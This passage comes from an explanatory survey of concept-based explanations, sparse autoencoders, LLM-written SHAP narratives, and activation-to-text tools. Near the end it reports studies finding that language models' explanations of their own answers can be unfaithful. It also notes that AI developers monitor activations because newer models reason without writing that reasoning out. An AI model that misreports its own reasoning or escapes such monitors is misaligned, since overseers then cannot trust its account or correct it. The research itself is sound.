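Here f_l(x) is the list of activations at layer l, h_k computes the score of class k from them, and X_k is the set of images of that class. S is the same kind of derivative as in gradient saliency, but with respect to a concept instead of a pixel.

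Suppose a layer has only two activations and the classifier for "striped" gives v = (0.8, 0.6). The third column of this table lists the sensitivities for four zebra photographs. The fourth column lists their sensitivities in a second run, in which different random images gave v = (0.6, 0.8).

| Zebra | Gradient | S, first run | S, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
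| 3 | (−2, 1) | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | (0.5, 2) | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| TCAV score | | 0.75 | 0.5 |

A score near 1 means moving towards "striped" raises the model's zebra output for almost every zebra image, and 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect. Even a random set of images produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random images, and keep a concept only if a t-test finds that its scores differ from 0.5.

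In two widely used image networks, "red" mattered for recognizing fire engines and "striped" for zebras, as expected. "Female" mattered for aprons, which suggests a bias in the training photographs. To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, then removed the captions to see which networks had depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test.

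They also tested a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, which is mild, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. This conflict with medical knowledge pointed to a real error, since the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. A search that preferred explanations compatible with the doctor's beliefs, like the one discussed in the previous section, might have hidden the error.

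### Concepts the network may lack

TCAV returns a direction even if the network has learned nothing like the audience's concept. An obvious check is to test whether the linear classifier can recognise the concept in images it was not trained on. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, report that such classifiers typically reach 80–95% accuracy, but accuracy was much lower in their own test on skin cancer.

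Researchers trained a network to recognise melanoma and looked in it for clinical concepts that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks. The classifiers for these concepts were only 50–65% accurate when the contrast images were random, and 60–75% accurate when experts had labelled the contrast images as lacking the concept. Classifiers for incidental properties, such as a ruler in the photograph or dark corners, reached 80–90%. The network's activations seem to separate these incidental properties much more clearly than the clinical concepts.

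This was hard to tell from the TCAV scores. Many of the medical concepts had consistent scores across layers, and irregular patterns scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would hope. Classifiers with low accuracy produced much the same scores as more accurate ones. The intended audience would have found the explanation highly plausible, but Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical directions could give meaningful scores.

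Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, raise a related doubt. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network first recognises a bed and uses it to recognise the room, which is unlikely if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. They measured how hard concepts and scenes are to recognise with normalised average precision, a detection score that allows for how common each item is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in a popular collection and 37.5% for the scenes they are used to explain. One method explained "bathroom" (43.3%) by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which scored lower (9.6% to 39.9%).

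The comparison slightly favours the scene scores, which came from a network trained to recognise scenes, while each concept had only a linear classifier on the features of a network trained for something else. But using features from a scene-trained network for the concepts made no significant difference, so this advantage is a less likely explanation for the gap.

### What the choice of examples changes

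Two people can have the same concept in mind but collect different pictures of it. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed directions for 32 concepts in one network, using two photo collections with labelled objects. The average cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The classifiers worked well on both collections, so poor accuracy can't be the main reason for the low similarity. The collections do differ in content, with dogs appearing in 12.0% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other.

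Different directions can produce the same TCAV scores, since the scores depend only on signs. But the explanations clearly changed between collections with a simpler method, which fits a weighted list of concepts to the network's predictions. With the first collection, this method explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, and with the second, by plaything and road. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing concept images that resemble the model's training data. A dermatologist who collects textbook pictures might therefore get a poor explanation of a network trained on phone photographs.

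The direction also depends on which random images are used. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves, under some technical assumptions, that the variance of the direction is inversely proportional to the number of random images, so using ten times as many cuts the variance to a tenth. In most of the paper's experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score did not fall in the same way. The second zebra in the table shows why. Its sensitivity is close to zero, so a tiny change in direction reverses the sign and moves the score by a quarter. The paper recommends dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the scores.

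*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) changes the score instead. It replaces each image's 0 or 1 with Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α controls how sharply the value rises around zero. An image with a sensitivity near zero then counts as about one half. With α = 1, the two runs in the table score 0.67 and 0.68 instead of 0.75 and 0.5. The paper uses all the images to estimate a single direction, and recommends scaling each image's sensitivity by its own uncertainty. With α set to match the average of the several-run method, it reports a variance about one third lower. Using a single direction conflicts less than it may seem to with the advice to average over runs, because that advice is for the original score.

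A more stable score is only useful if the direction represents the right concept. The result also depends on the layer tested. For each pair of a concept and a class, Nicolson and colleagues measured how consistently the concept raised or lowered the class score across layers. Their scale runs from 0 for an even split between layers to 1 for full agreement, with 0.5 for a three-to-one split. Agreement averaged 0.84 on artificial images and 0.87 on photographs, but 23% of the pairs for artificial images and 14% for photographs scored 0.5 or less. Testing a single layer would not reveal this disagreement.

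### Concepts that overlap

A direction for "red" can also respond to things that tend to occur with red. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with artificial images of coloured shapes. In one version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In another, only triangles could be red. They computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which does not depend on colour. In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers, but in the second, "red" did too.

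The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues infer that it probably did not use red, but the accuracy isn't enough to show this. Red always means triangle in these images, so a network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle would make no mistakes either. Their result does establish that TCAV can't distinguish a network that uses red from one that doesn't. Doing so would require an intervention on the concept itself.

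Overlap also complicated the skin cancer test. When the contrast images had no vascular structures, the direction for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to "irregular vascular structures" than to any other concept. Both directions probably represent the presence of vascular structures, which their examples had in common. A doctor who reads "irregular" in the explanation would draw the wrong conclusion, even though experts labelled every image correctly.

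A partial remedy in the original TCAV paper is to train the classifier to distinguish one concept from another, such as striped from dotted, instead of from random images. The resulting direction represents the difference between the two concepts. For the dermatologist, the right contrast would be regular versus irregular, although the classifier might still fail to learn it.

### Splitting a saliency map by concept

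TCAV describes a whole class and does not indicate where in an image the concept appears. Concept relevance propagation does this for a single prediction. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, built it on an older method that starts with the class score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. Each unit j passes its share R_j to the units below it in proportion to what they contributed. The new method adds a filter:

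$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,m_j\,R_j$$

Here z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j, and z_j is the sum of those contributions. The filter m_j is 1 for the units the user selects and 0 for all others in that layer. If every m_j is 1, the result is the ordinary saliency map. Selecting one channel (a group of units that detect the same pattern across the image) gives the part of the map that passes through that channel.

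For example, suppose 0.7 of a class score of 1.0 passes through a channel that responds to dots and 0.3 through a channel that responds to red. If a pixel supplies 10% of the dot channel's input and 50% of the red channel's, the ordinary map gives it 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.22. Concept relevance propagation instead puts 0.07 in a map for dots and 0.15 in a map for red.

Achtibat and colleagues applied this to a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The ordinary map mainly highlighted the head. The separate maps showed channels for a red spot and black eyes on the head, two channels for dots on the body, and one for stripes on the wings. The dots were the most relevant feature for this prediction, which a reader could not learn from the ordinary map.

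The channels come without names. To help people name them, the method collects the images in which a channel was most relevant to the prediction and crops them to the relevant part. The names "red spot" and "black eyes" are the researchers' interpretations of these crops. The audience therefore uses its prior knowledge after the computation, to recognise what the crops have in common. Nobody has to collect concept images beforehand, but two people may give the same channel different names.

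### Concepts that nobody chose

TCAV can only test concepts that someone thinks of, so it could easily miss the horse classifier's watermark. Sparse autoencoders look for concepts without a list. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a much longer list of numbers f, and then reconstructs x from that list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}f+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

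ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training keeps the reconstruction x̂ close to x while forcing most entries of f to be zero, so typically fewer than 1% of the units are active for any input. Researchers hope that each unit then represents one concept.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, put the usual size at 16,384 to 262,144 units, far too many to label by hand, so researchers ask a language model to write the labels. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical method. It takes short extracts from documents that activate a unit to different degrees, highlights the words on which the unit was most active, and asks a language model for a label of at most 20 words. The language model then uses the label to predict how strongly each of 50 documents activates the unit. The label's score is the rank correlation between the predicted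 and actual levels.

A high score means that the label predicts when the unit is active, but the score depends heavily on how hard the test is. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses a multiple-choice test, in which a judge model looks at images that strongly activate a unit and picks the right description out of five. The four wrong descriptions belong to other units chosen at random. If those four described other body parts, the judge could easily pick a label as broad as "chest scan", even if the unit responded only to one particular abnormality.

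*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats a unit's label as a hypothesis to test on new examples, including ones that resemble the concept but lack it. It also recommends checking whether the label fits unrelated units. A reader would learn little about any one unit from a label that fits several.

When a label scores badly, the fault may lie with the autoencoder or with the language model. *DECODE* is a tool for telling these apart. Three language models label each unit independently, three measures score the labels, and human experts inspect selected cases and sort the units into five categories:

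| Category | What went wrong | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | Nothing | None |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a pattern in spelling or word form | Language model |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone | Language model |
| Noisy activation | The unit's examples have no common pattern | Autoencoder |
| Incoherent splitting | Two units divide one concept arbitrarily | Autoencoder |

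For instance, a unit may be active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". A label about friends and addresses would miss that these are spelling mistakes. In a case study with three experts, a classifier trained on the experts' decisions extended them to all 16,384 units of an autoencoder. The approach treats agreement between the labels as a sign of reliability. This is reasonable, but language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and the scoring measures also rely on language models.

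In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used image collections in which people had already marked concepts, such as a bird's belly pattern, instead of relying on language-model labels. For each concept, they looked for the group of units that best matched it. They then compared pairs of artificial images that differed in exactly one property, such as whether the belly was solid or striped. If the units matched to "striped belly" represent that concept, they should become active when the stripes appear and inactive when the stripes disappear.

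Their method counts a concept as present if any unit in the group is active. That works well when an autoencoder has split striped bellies into several kinds, each with its own unit. It works less well in one of their own examples, where one unit responds to stripes and another to bellies, because only the two together indicate a striped belly.

Klotz and colleagues also ran the evaluation on untrained autoencoders with random weights, which should score badly. Only their own two measures reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, so a good score on any of the other measures they compared is weak evidence that the units mean anything to people. Larger autoencoders matched the human concepts better statistically, but their matched units tended to respond less reliably when the concept changed. Extra units give more chances to find one that merely correlates with a concept,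 for example through the background. They recommend autoencoders of moderate size.

### When a label fits only part of the behaviour

A unit's name may leave out much of what the unit responds to. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a method that labels each neuron with the concept whose image regions best overlap the regions where the neuron is active. They labelled 123 neurons once with each of the same two photo collections as before, and 60 neurons got very different labels. One was labelled "pool table" with the first collection, with an overlap score of 0.069, and "horse" with the second, with a score of 0.171. Perfect overlap would score 1, so each label describes only a small part of what that neuron does.

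Achtibat and colleagues found that channel 361 of an image network plays different roles for different classes. It detects thin white lettering, including watermarks on photographs of safes, mops and screws. For these classes the channel is a shortcut, like the watermark in the horse photographs. But the network also uses it to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. The label "watermark detector" would help someone debug the "safe" class, but it would wrongly suggest a fault in the "puma" class. Someone who removed the channel because of its label could make the network worse at recognising pumas.

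Even a label that covers everything a unit responds to may not describe how the network uses that unit. Four channels in a later layer all respond to buttons on both laptops and remote controls, so the label "buttons" fits all of them. But the two channels for round buttons count in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while one for keyboard layouts does the opposite.

*From Input to Output* (2026) describes a similar gap in language models. A unit may become active when the text mentions cats, and then make the word "cute" more likely in the output. The label "cat" would describe the unit's input but not its effect, which "cute" would describe. The paper proposes an automated agent that describes the input, the effect, and how the two are connected, and accepts the result only if all three descriptions pass their tests.

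### Changing the model instead

If a network doesn't represent the audience's concepts, developers can train one that does. This can make explanations easier to read, but it also changes the model being explained. Suppose the clinic's doctors want a score based on glucose alone. If patients' outcomes follow the old formula on average, the best replacement is 0.8·glucose, which absorbs some of the effect of weight. A patient with average glucose and a weight of 2 scored 0.8 under the old model and was flagged, but scores 0 under the new model and isn't flagged. Explaining the new model can't show that patient why the old one flagged them.

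A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, first predicts a fixed list of named concepts and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. A bird classifier might predict "striped wing" and "red crown" before it predicts the species. Training requires images with labels for every concept and penalises errors in both the concepts and the species. A user can read the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong.

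The concept names are only as reliable as the model's predictions of those concepts. On a standard collection of bird photographs, Ramaswamy and colleagues found a median normalised average precision of 2.3% for the concepts used in bottleneck models, against 65.9% for the species. They measured this with linear classifiers on another network's features, so a bottleneck trained on the concepts might do better. Nicolson and colleagues also cite a study by Raman and colleagues in which bottleneck models sometimes predicted a concept from parts of the image far from the object. A unit named "striped wing" could therefore depend partly on the background, and its name would mislead readers as a bad autoencoder label would.

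Concept whitening makes a smaller change to the network. As Beckh and colleagues describe it, developers replace a standard layer with one that first removes the correlations between its activations. Further training on labelled examples then aligns individual axes of the layer with chosen concepts, such as "aeroplane" and "person". This directly addresses the overlap problem in TCAV, but can't fully remove it when two concepts are correlated in the images themselves, because two uncorrelated axes can't both follow correlated concepts exactly.

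Developers can also leave the architecture alone and penalise unwanted attributions during training. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, write the general form as

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x,y}\mathcal{L}\bigl(f(x),y\bigr)+\lambda\sum_x\Omega\bigl(\Phi(f,x)\bigr)$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction error over n examples. Φ gives the attributions for input x, Ω measures how badly they conflict with prior knowledge, and λ sets how much the conflict counts. Methods differ mainly in Φ and Ω. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), an expert marks irrelevant inputs and the method penalises the squared gradient at those inputs. CDEP (contextual decomposition explanation penalisation), which researchers used to discourage a model from relying on the coloured patches in skin-cancer images,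 can also penalise attributions to groups of features and their interactions.

An expert may know which facts about a feature matter without knowing how important the feature should be. Weinberger and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict each feature's importance from such facts, and penalise the main network when its attributions differ from the prediction. They tested this on brain tissue, predicting the level of a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease from the activity of 12,326 genes in 1,742 samples. The prior knowledge included whether each gene is known to regulate others. Over five splits of the data, the average errors were:

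| Training | Mean squared error ± standard error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.78 ± 0.15 |
| Standard penalty on large weights (L1) | 0.74 ± 0.12 |
| Attribution penalty, random noise as prior knowledge | 0.82 ± 0.15 |
| Attribution penalty, facts about the genes | 0.67 ± 0.13 |

The comparison with random noise suggests that the facts themselves helped, not just the extra penalty. But the ranges overlap, so the improvement in prediction of about 14% over the ordinary network is uncertain. Better prediction also does not establish that a biologist would understand the network better.

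A model can still use a feature when the penalty on it is low, because the attribution method used to compute the penalty can miss that use. For example, a gradient penalty on the input of Sundararajan and colleagues' one-variable network would be zero wherever the output is flat. Training could then produce a model that still relies on that input, with an explanation that assigns the input no importance.

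## Using language models to rewrite explanations for a reader

Developers can also leave the model and its scores unchanged and have a language model put the scores into sentences. It could write up the same three scores as a technical note for a clinician and as a letter for a patient. But its training text contains a lot about exercise, weight and diabetes that is unrelated to the clinic's formula, and some of that can end up in the letter.

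### From scores to prose

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, use a typical pipeline. A classifier makes a prediction about a person, SHAP scores the features, and the program keeps the three with the largest scores, positive or negative. The prompt for the language model then has five parts:

1. a description of the data and of what the classifier predicts
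2. an explanation of what SHAP values mean
3. the person's feature values, next to the averages for people who got the favourable outcome, with the predicted probability and the threshold
4. the three top features and their scores
5. instructions about content and style

The language model writes a narrative of up to 250 words for a lay reader. A more specific reader profile, such as "a cardiologist" or "a patient with no medical training", would go in the instructions. *NEURON* (2026), a system for clinical use, also gives the language model retrieved text.

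Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, told the language model to suggest briefly why each feature might have had its effect. SHAP scores don't include these reasons, so the model has to supply them from general knowledge. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call these additions assumptions and treat reasonable ones as part of a good narrative.

### Two versions of the same scores

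The clinic's patient has scores of 0 for exercise, 0.4 for weight and 0.6 for glucose. A language model might write the following for the two readers:

| Reader | Sentence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | The model scored this patient 1.0, above the threshold of 0.5. | Model output |
| Clinician | Relative to an average patient, glucose contributed 0.6, weight 0.4 and exercise 0. | Scores |
| Clinician | The pattern suggests insulin resistance. | Added |
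| Patient | The program flagged you mainly because of your blood glucose, and partly because of your weight. | Scores |
| Patient | Both are above the clinic's average. | Feature values |
| Patient | Low activity has probably pushed both of them up. | Added |
| Patient | More exercise would lower your risk. | Added |

The sentence about low activity happens to match the clinic's equations, but the language model had no access to them. It could easily have written the same sentence about a patient whose weight and glucose were high because of a steroid.

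The last sentence also changes the subject from the risk score to the patient's actual risk. A developer who wants advice in the letter could put the causal graph in the prompt and have the letter attribute the advice to the graph. Otherwise, the clinician reads that exercise contributed nothing, the patient reads that exercise is the solution, and neither can tell that the first statement is about the score and the second is about the actual risk.

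### Checking a narrative against its scores

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues introduced an automatic check that later systems use. A second language model reads the narrative without seeing the scores and extracts three things for each feature: its value, the direction of its effect, and its rank in importance. Ordinary code compares these with the original table. The accuracy for each kind of statement is

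$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{number of correct statements}}{\text{number of statements extracted}}$$

If the patient's letter gave weight as the main reason and glucose as the second, both directions would be correct but both ranks would be wrong, so the swap would count as two errors.

The extraction step seems fairly reliable. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues scrambled the scores behind 60 narratives, and the check flagged all 60. It wrongly flagged one of 53 correct narratives written by people. People writing from the same instructions also made errors, getting about 97% of directions and 94–97% of ranks correct.

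Van den Bulck and colleagues applied the check to decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. They took 100 people with an unfavourable decision from each of four datasets, and had five language models write to each of them. The percentages of correct statements were:

| Language model | Values | Directions | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
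| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

These rates are per statement, and each narrative covers three features. If the errors were independent, about one in six GPT-4.1 narratives and nearly two in three GPT-4o mini narratives would have at least one direction wrong.

The check can also guide corrections. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, send the list of errors back to the language model, which revises the narrative. Of 100 narratives from the worst of four runs, about 30 contained an error at first, and 3 still did after two revisions by Claude Sonnet 4.5. One language model did the extraction for both the revisions and the scoring, so the final count would miss any error that the model consistently missed.

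Improving the prose sometimes made the narratives less accurate. When He and Martens added a second critic to improve the flow, 28 of the 100 narratives still had errors at the end. This critic sometimes suggested grouping similar features, which changed their apparent ranks, or reversing a direction to fit common sense.

None of these checks tests the reasons a narrative gives. The patient's letter in the table would score 100% on values, directions and ranks, even though two of its four sentences have no basis in the scores. *NEURON* reports that the features its narratives mention account for 94% of the total SHAP score, and that the narratives score 0.79 for sensemaking, compared with 0.27 for the raw SHAP output. But a narrative could mention every important feature and still give a false reason for each. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) adds that high ratings are not evidence of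 practical value, and describes such narratives as cues for trust rather than aids to decisions.

### When common sense overrides the scores

If a language model's general knowledge affects how it reports the scores, its errors should lean towards what people usually believe. Van den Bulck and colleagues found this pattern. In 86% of the cases where a narrative got a feature's direction wrong, it presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The researchers call these statements plausible falsehoods. The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Ministral 14B, made this mistake for 51–59% of favourable features, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it for 3%.

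In the promotion data, the classifier always counted one to five years of experience in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 narratives, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment", which may be true of many workplaces. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so the narratives got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

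Sometimes all three top features counted in the person's favour, so none of them could explain an unfavourable prediction. In these cases, Ministral 14B and Mistral Large described strengths as weaknesses. For example, explanations for students who had never failed a class included "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a credit-risk narrative in which only one of four checkable statements had the right direction. According to the scores, age, income and the intention to fund a business venture all lowered the borrower's risk, but the narrative presented all three as raising it. It also presented the venture as the distinctive factor. According to the scores, it was the size of the loan, which the narrative left out.

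Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested the influence of common sense more directly by reversing the sign of every score and the order of the top features before giving them to the language model. A faithful explanation would keep the reversed signs, even absurd ones. Given the usual error rate, about 4% of the signs should have returned to their original direction, but between 15% and 31% did, depending on the language model. In the student data, the models most often corrected the sign for past failures, where the reversed table implied that failing classes helps a student pass.

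The reversed tables also contained each feature's value and average, which gave the language models a clue to the original direction, and real scores are rarely as absurd as these. The test therefore probably exaggerates how often a language model would alter a real explanation, but it shows that errors are more likely when an explanation conflicts with common sense. He and Martens saw the same thing with real scores, when one classifier counted a lack of family support in a student's favour and the narrative described it as a disadvantage.

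For the remaining 69–85% of reversed signs, the language models reported the false direction as instructed, usually with a reason. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had hoped to catch bad reasons using perplexity, which measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. For one model, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". But for two of the four models that wrote narratives, the reasons had lower perplexity in the reversed narratives than in the normal ones. A language model can apparently produce a natural-sounding reason for either direction, so a convincing reason is very weak evidence that the direction is right.

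Both kinds of failure matter most when the classifier has learned something false, as the eye-disease network had. A narrative could hide the conflict with medical knowledge by stating the correct fact instead of what the network learned, or make the error seem sensible by inventing a mechanism.

### What a reader profile can add by accident

In the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, each narrative addressed the person whose data were in the prompt, so facts about that person were facts about the reader. The classifiers did not use protected attributes such as sex, race or health, and the researchers said so in the prompts. They compared narratives with these attributes disclosed, withheld, or swapped for another value.

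Disclosure changed the content of the narratives. For students in poor health, GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of narratives, and in nearly half of those mentions it claimed that health affected the outcome. Changing only the health label raised the share of narratives that mentioned health from 2% to 44%. Health has the same role here as exercise does in the clinic example.

In 38% of narratives for non-white law school applicants and 12% for white applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 truthfully assured the applicant that race and gender had played no part in the decision. These assurances left less room for other information. When race was disclosed, narratives for non-white applicants mentioned an average of 14.7% of the less important features, compared with 28.0% when it was withheld.

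Withholding the attributes mostly removed these effects. It did not remove the wrong directions, which came from feature values such as years of experience. A reader profile seems safer if it states what the person knows and needs to do rather than who they are, although some medical explanations need the patient's age or sex.

### A model explaining its own answer

The narratives above describe a separate classifier, and readers can check them against a table of scores. A language model that explains its own predictions has no such table. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) creates one by computing SHAP scores for the model's credit predictions, so readers can compare the model's explanations with those scores.

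*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses attribution scores to compare how much each input word influences a model's answer and how much it influences the explanation. If the answer depended mainly on a borrower's income but the explanation depended mainly on age, the scores would disagree. A faster method based on LIME makes this practical for tens of thousands of examples, while earlier work managed about a hundred. Agreement would not prove the explanation true, because an explanation can depend on the same input words as the answer and still be false.

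General knowledge is a problem here too. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied models that decide whether two records, such as two listings for a book, describe the same item. Asked how it had scored each attribute, one model described a general rule in which attributes that differ get positive scores, attributes that match get negative scores, and the size depends on how well that kind of attribute usually distinguishes items. This rule would produce sensible scores without any information about how the model had reached its decision. The description of the rule is itself a self-explanation, so it may also be wrong. But the study also found that the attributes ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 scored highly were often not the ones they changed in their own counterfactuals, as one would expect if at least one of the two explanations were unfaithful.

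### Translating internal activity into text

Other tools start from a network's activations. One is the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the usual construction, in which the oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholders, and researchers insert one activation vector at each placeholder. They train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know, for example because the answer was in the text that produced the activations.

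An activation oracle can fail to report a concept that is present in the activations, so a concept's absence from its answer is only weak evidence that the activations lack it. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, also list hallucinated and vague answers as problems. Evaluation is difficult because an oracle may recover the input text from the activations and answer from that text, which doesn't show what the model did with it. The researchers made four changes to the training procedure, but the gains in capability were marginal.

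*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree can reduce hallucinations. In an informal example from *Activation Oracles* (2025), a model wrote 14 details about a film, three of them false. An activation oracle flagged three details as doubtful, two of which were false, but asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well.

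Oracles need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement. Their tool resembles a sparse autoencoder, but a few paragraphs of text take the place of the long list of units. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector h into text. Another, the reconstructor, reads only the text and produces an estimate ĥ of the vector. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which the researchers report as the fraction of variance explained:

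$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here h̄ is the average activation vector. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Without preparation the verbalizer writes nonsense, so both models are first trained on summaries that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote of text snippets. This brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and the main training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

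The reward depends only on reconstruction, so it never penalises the verbalizer for a false claim, as the forum post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* points out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the text in other ways, such as having another language model compare claims about the input with the input itself. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for their tool on Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, but only 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details were. For instance, a description of a passage on Korean history might get the dynasty right but name a source that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred at several nearby words were more likely to be true. In one test, editing a description and feeding the result back into the model also changed its output as expected about half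 the time.

Those percentages concern claims about the input, which anyone can read. The error rate may be different for claims about the model's internal state, which readers can't check in the same way.

*how robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the text depends on the initial summaries. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. One autoencoder started from Claude's ordinary summaries and another from deliberately false ones. After training, their FVE was almost the same, 0.70 and 0.68, but 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims were implausible. The first autoencoder's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. A high FVE is therefore poor evidence that the text is true. The post suggests that a few correct elements, especially the last word of the input, may carry most of the information the reconstructor needs.

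Training removed some of what Claude had added. When Claude's summaries all expressed a love of Carthage, the theme appeared in only 0.6% of the descriptions after 200 training steps, probably because it didn't help reconstruction. Background knowledge about the input is harder to remove because it does help reconstruction. The post on rewards cites an experiment in which a language model that saw only the text, not the activations, wrote descriptions that produced about equally good reconstructions. Such a description could contain a reader's ordinary interpretation of the passage and nothing specific to the model.

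The tools can still suggest what to investigate. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the first Russian word appeared, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect a fault in the training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples were independent evidence, so the conclusion did not depend on the descriptions being accurate.

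Anthropic now uses tools that translate activations into text in production monitors as well as in individual investigations. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring their written reasoning may catch less. Lindsey's team considers the tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

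## Whether tailored explanations help people

The letter to the clinic's patient could match the SHAP scores perfectly and still not help the patient. Researchers have to test an explanation on people to find out whether it helps. They can measure whether participants like it, predict the model's output better, catch more of the model's errors, or make better decisions. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

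In *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning*, Schneider and Handali (2019) wrote that designers can adapt an explanation's complexity, the information it includes, and its presentation to the reader. They also distinguished an explanation's plausibility from its comprehensibility, by which they meant how much the explanation helps someone perform a task.

### What people like

People seem to like explanations they can act on. In *One counterfactual does not make an explanation*, Butz, Hommersom and colleagues analysed questionnaires from 49 people who chose between pairs of counterfactuals about heartburn, a car accident and a loan. For heartburn, one option changed a direct cause (less stomach acid) and the other changed something easier to control (eating a banana). Participants preferred the more actionable option in 402 of 637 answers. The preference was strongest for heartburn,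 at 70%, and weakest for the loan, at 57%, where the preference could be due to chance. Participants chose the explanation that seemed more useful, but the questionnaire did not test whether it was.

Fitting an explanation to someone's expertise is harder. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) compared an ordinary AI assistant with one that adjusted its answers to the expertise of people taking a test. Participants rated the adjusted answers higher for helpfulness (3.08 against 2.84) but lower for understandability (3.46 against 3.61). Experts thought the adjusted answers suited their level better, while non-experts preferred the ordinary assistant. The paper suggests that the answers for non-experts may still have contained advanced terms, and that the adjusted answers were too wordy.

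*Mind the Prompt* (2026) had a language model explain task plans to different kinds of readers, and asked participants to identify the intended reader. In an agricultural example, they were right for 90% of the explanations for AI experts but only 23.3% of those for non-experts. In a construction example, they again did worst on the explanations for non-experts, getting 36.7% right. Telling a language model to write for non-experts evidently doesn't guarantee that people can tell who the text is for.

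Age, gender and personality may also be a poor basis for tailoring explanations. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) found that few of the characteristics it examined were related to how well people understood a system. It suggests that researchers may use such characteristics partly because they are easy to obtain.

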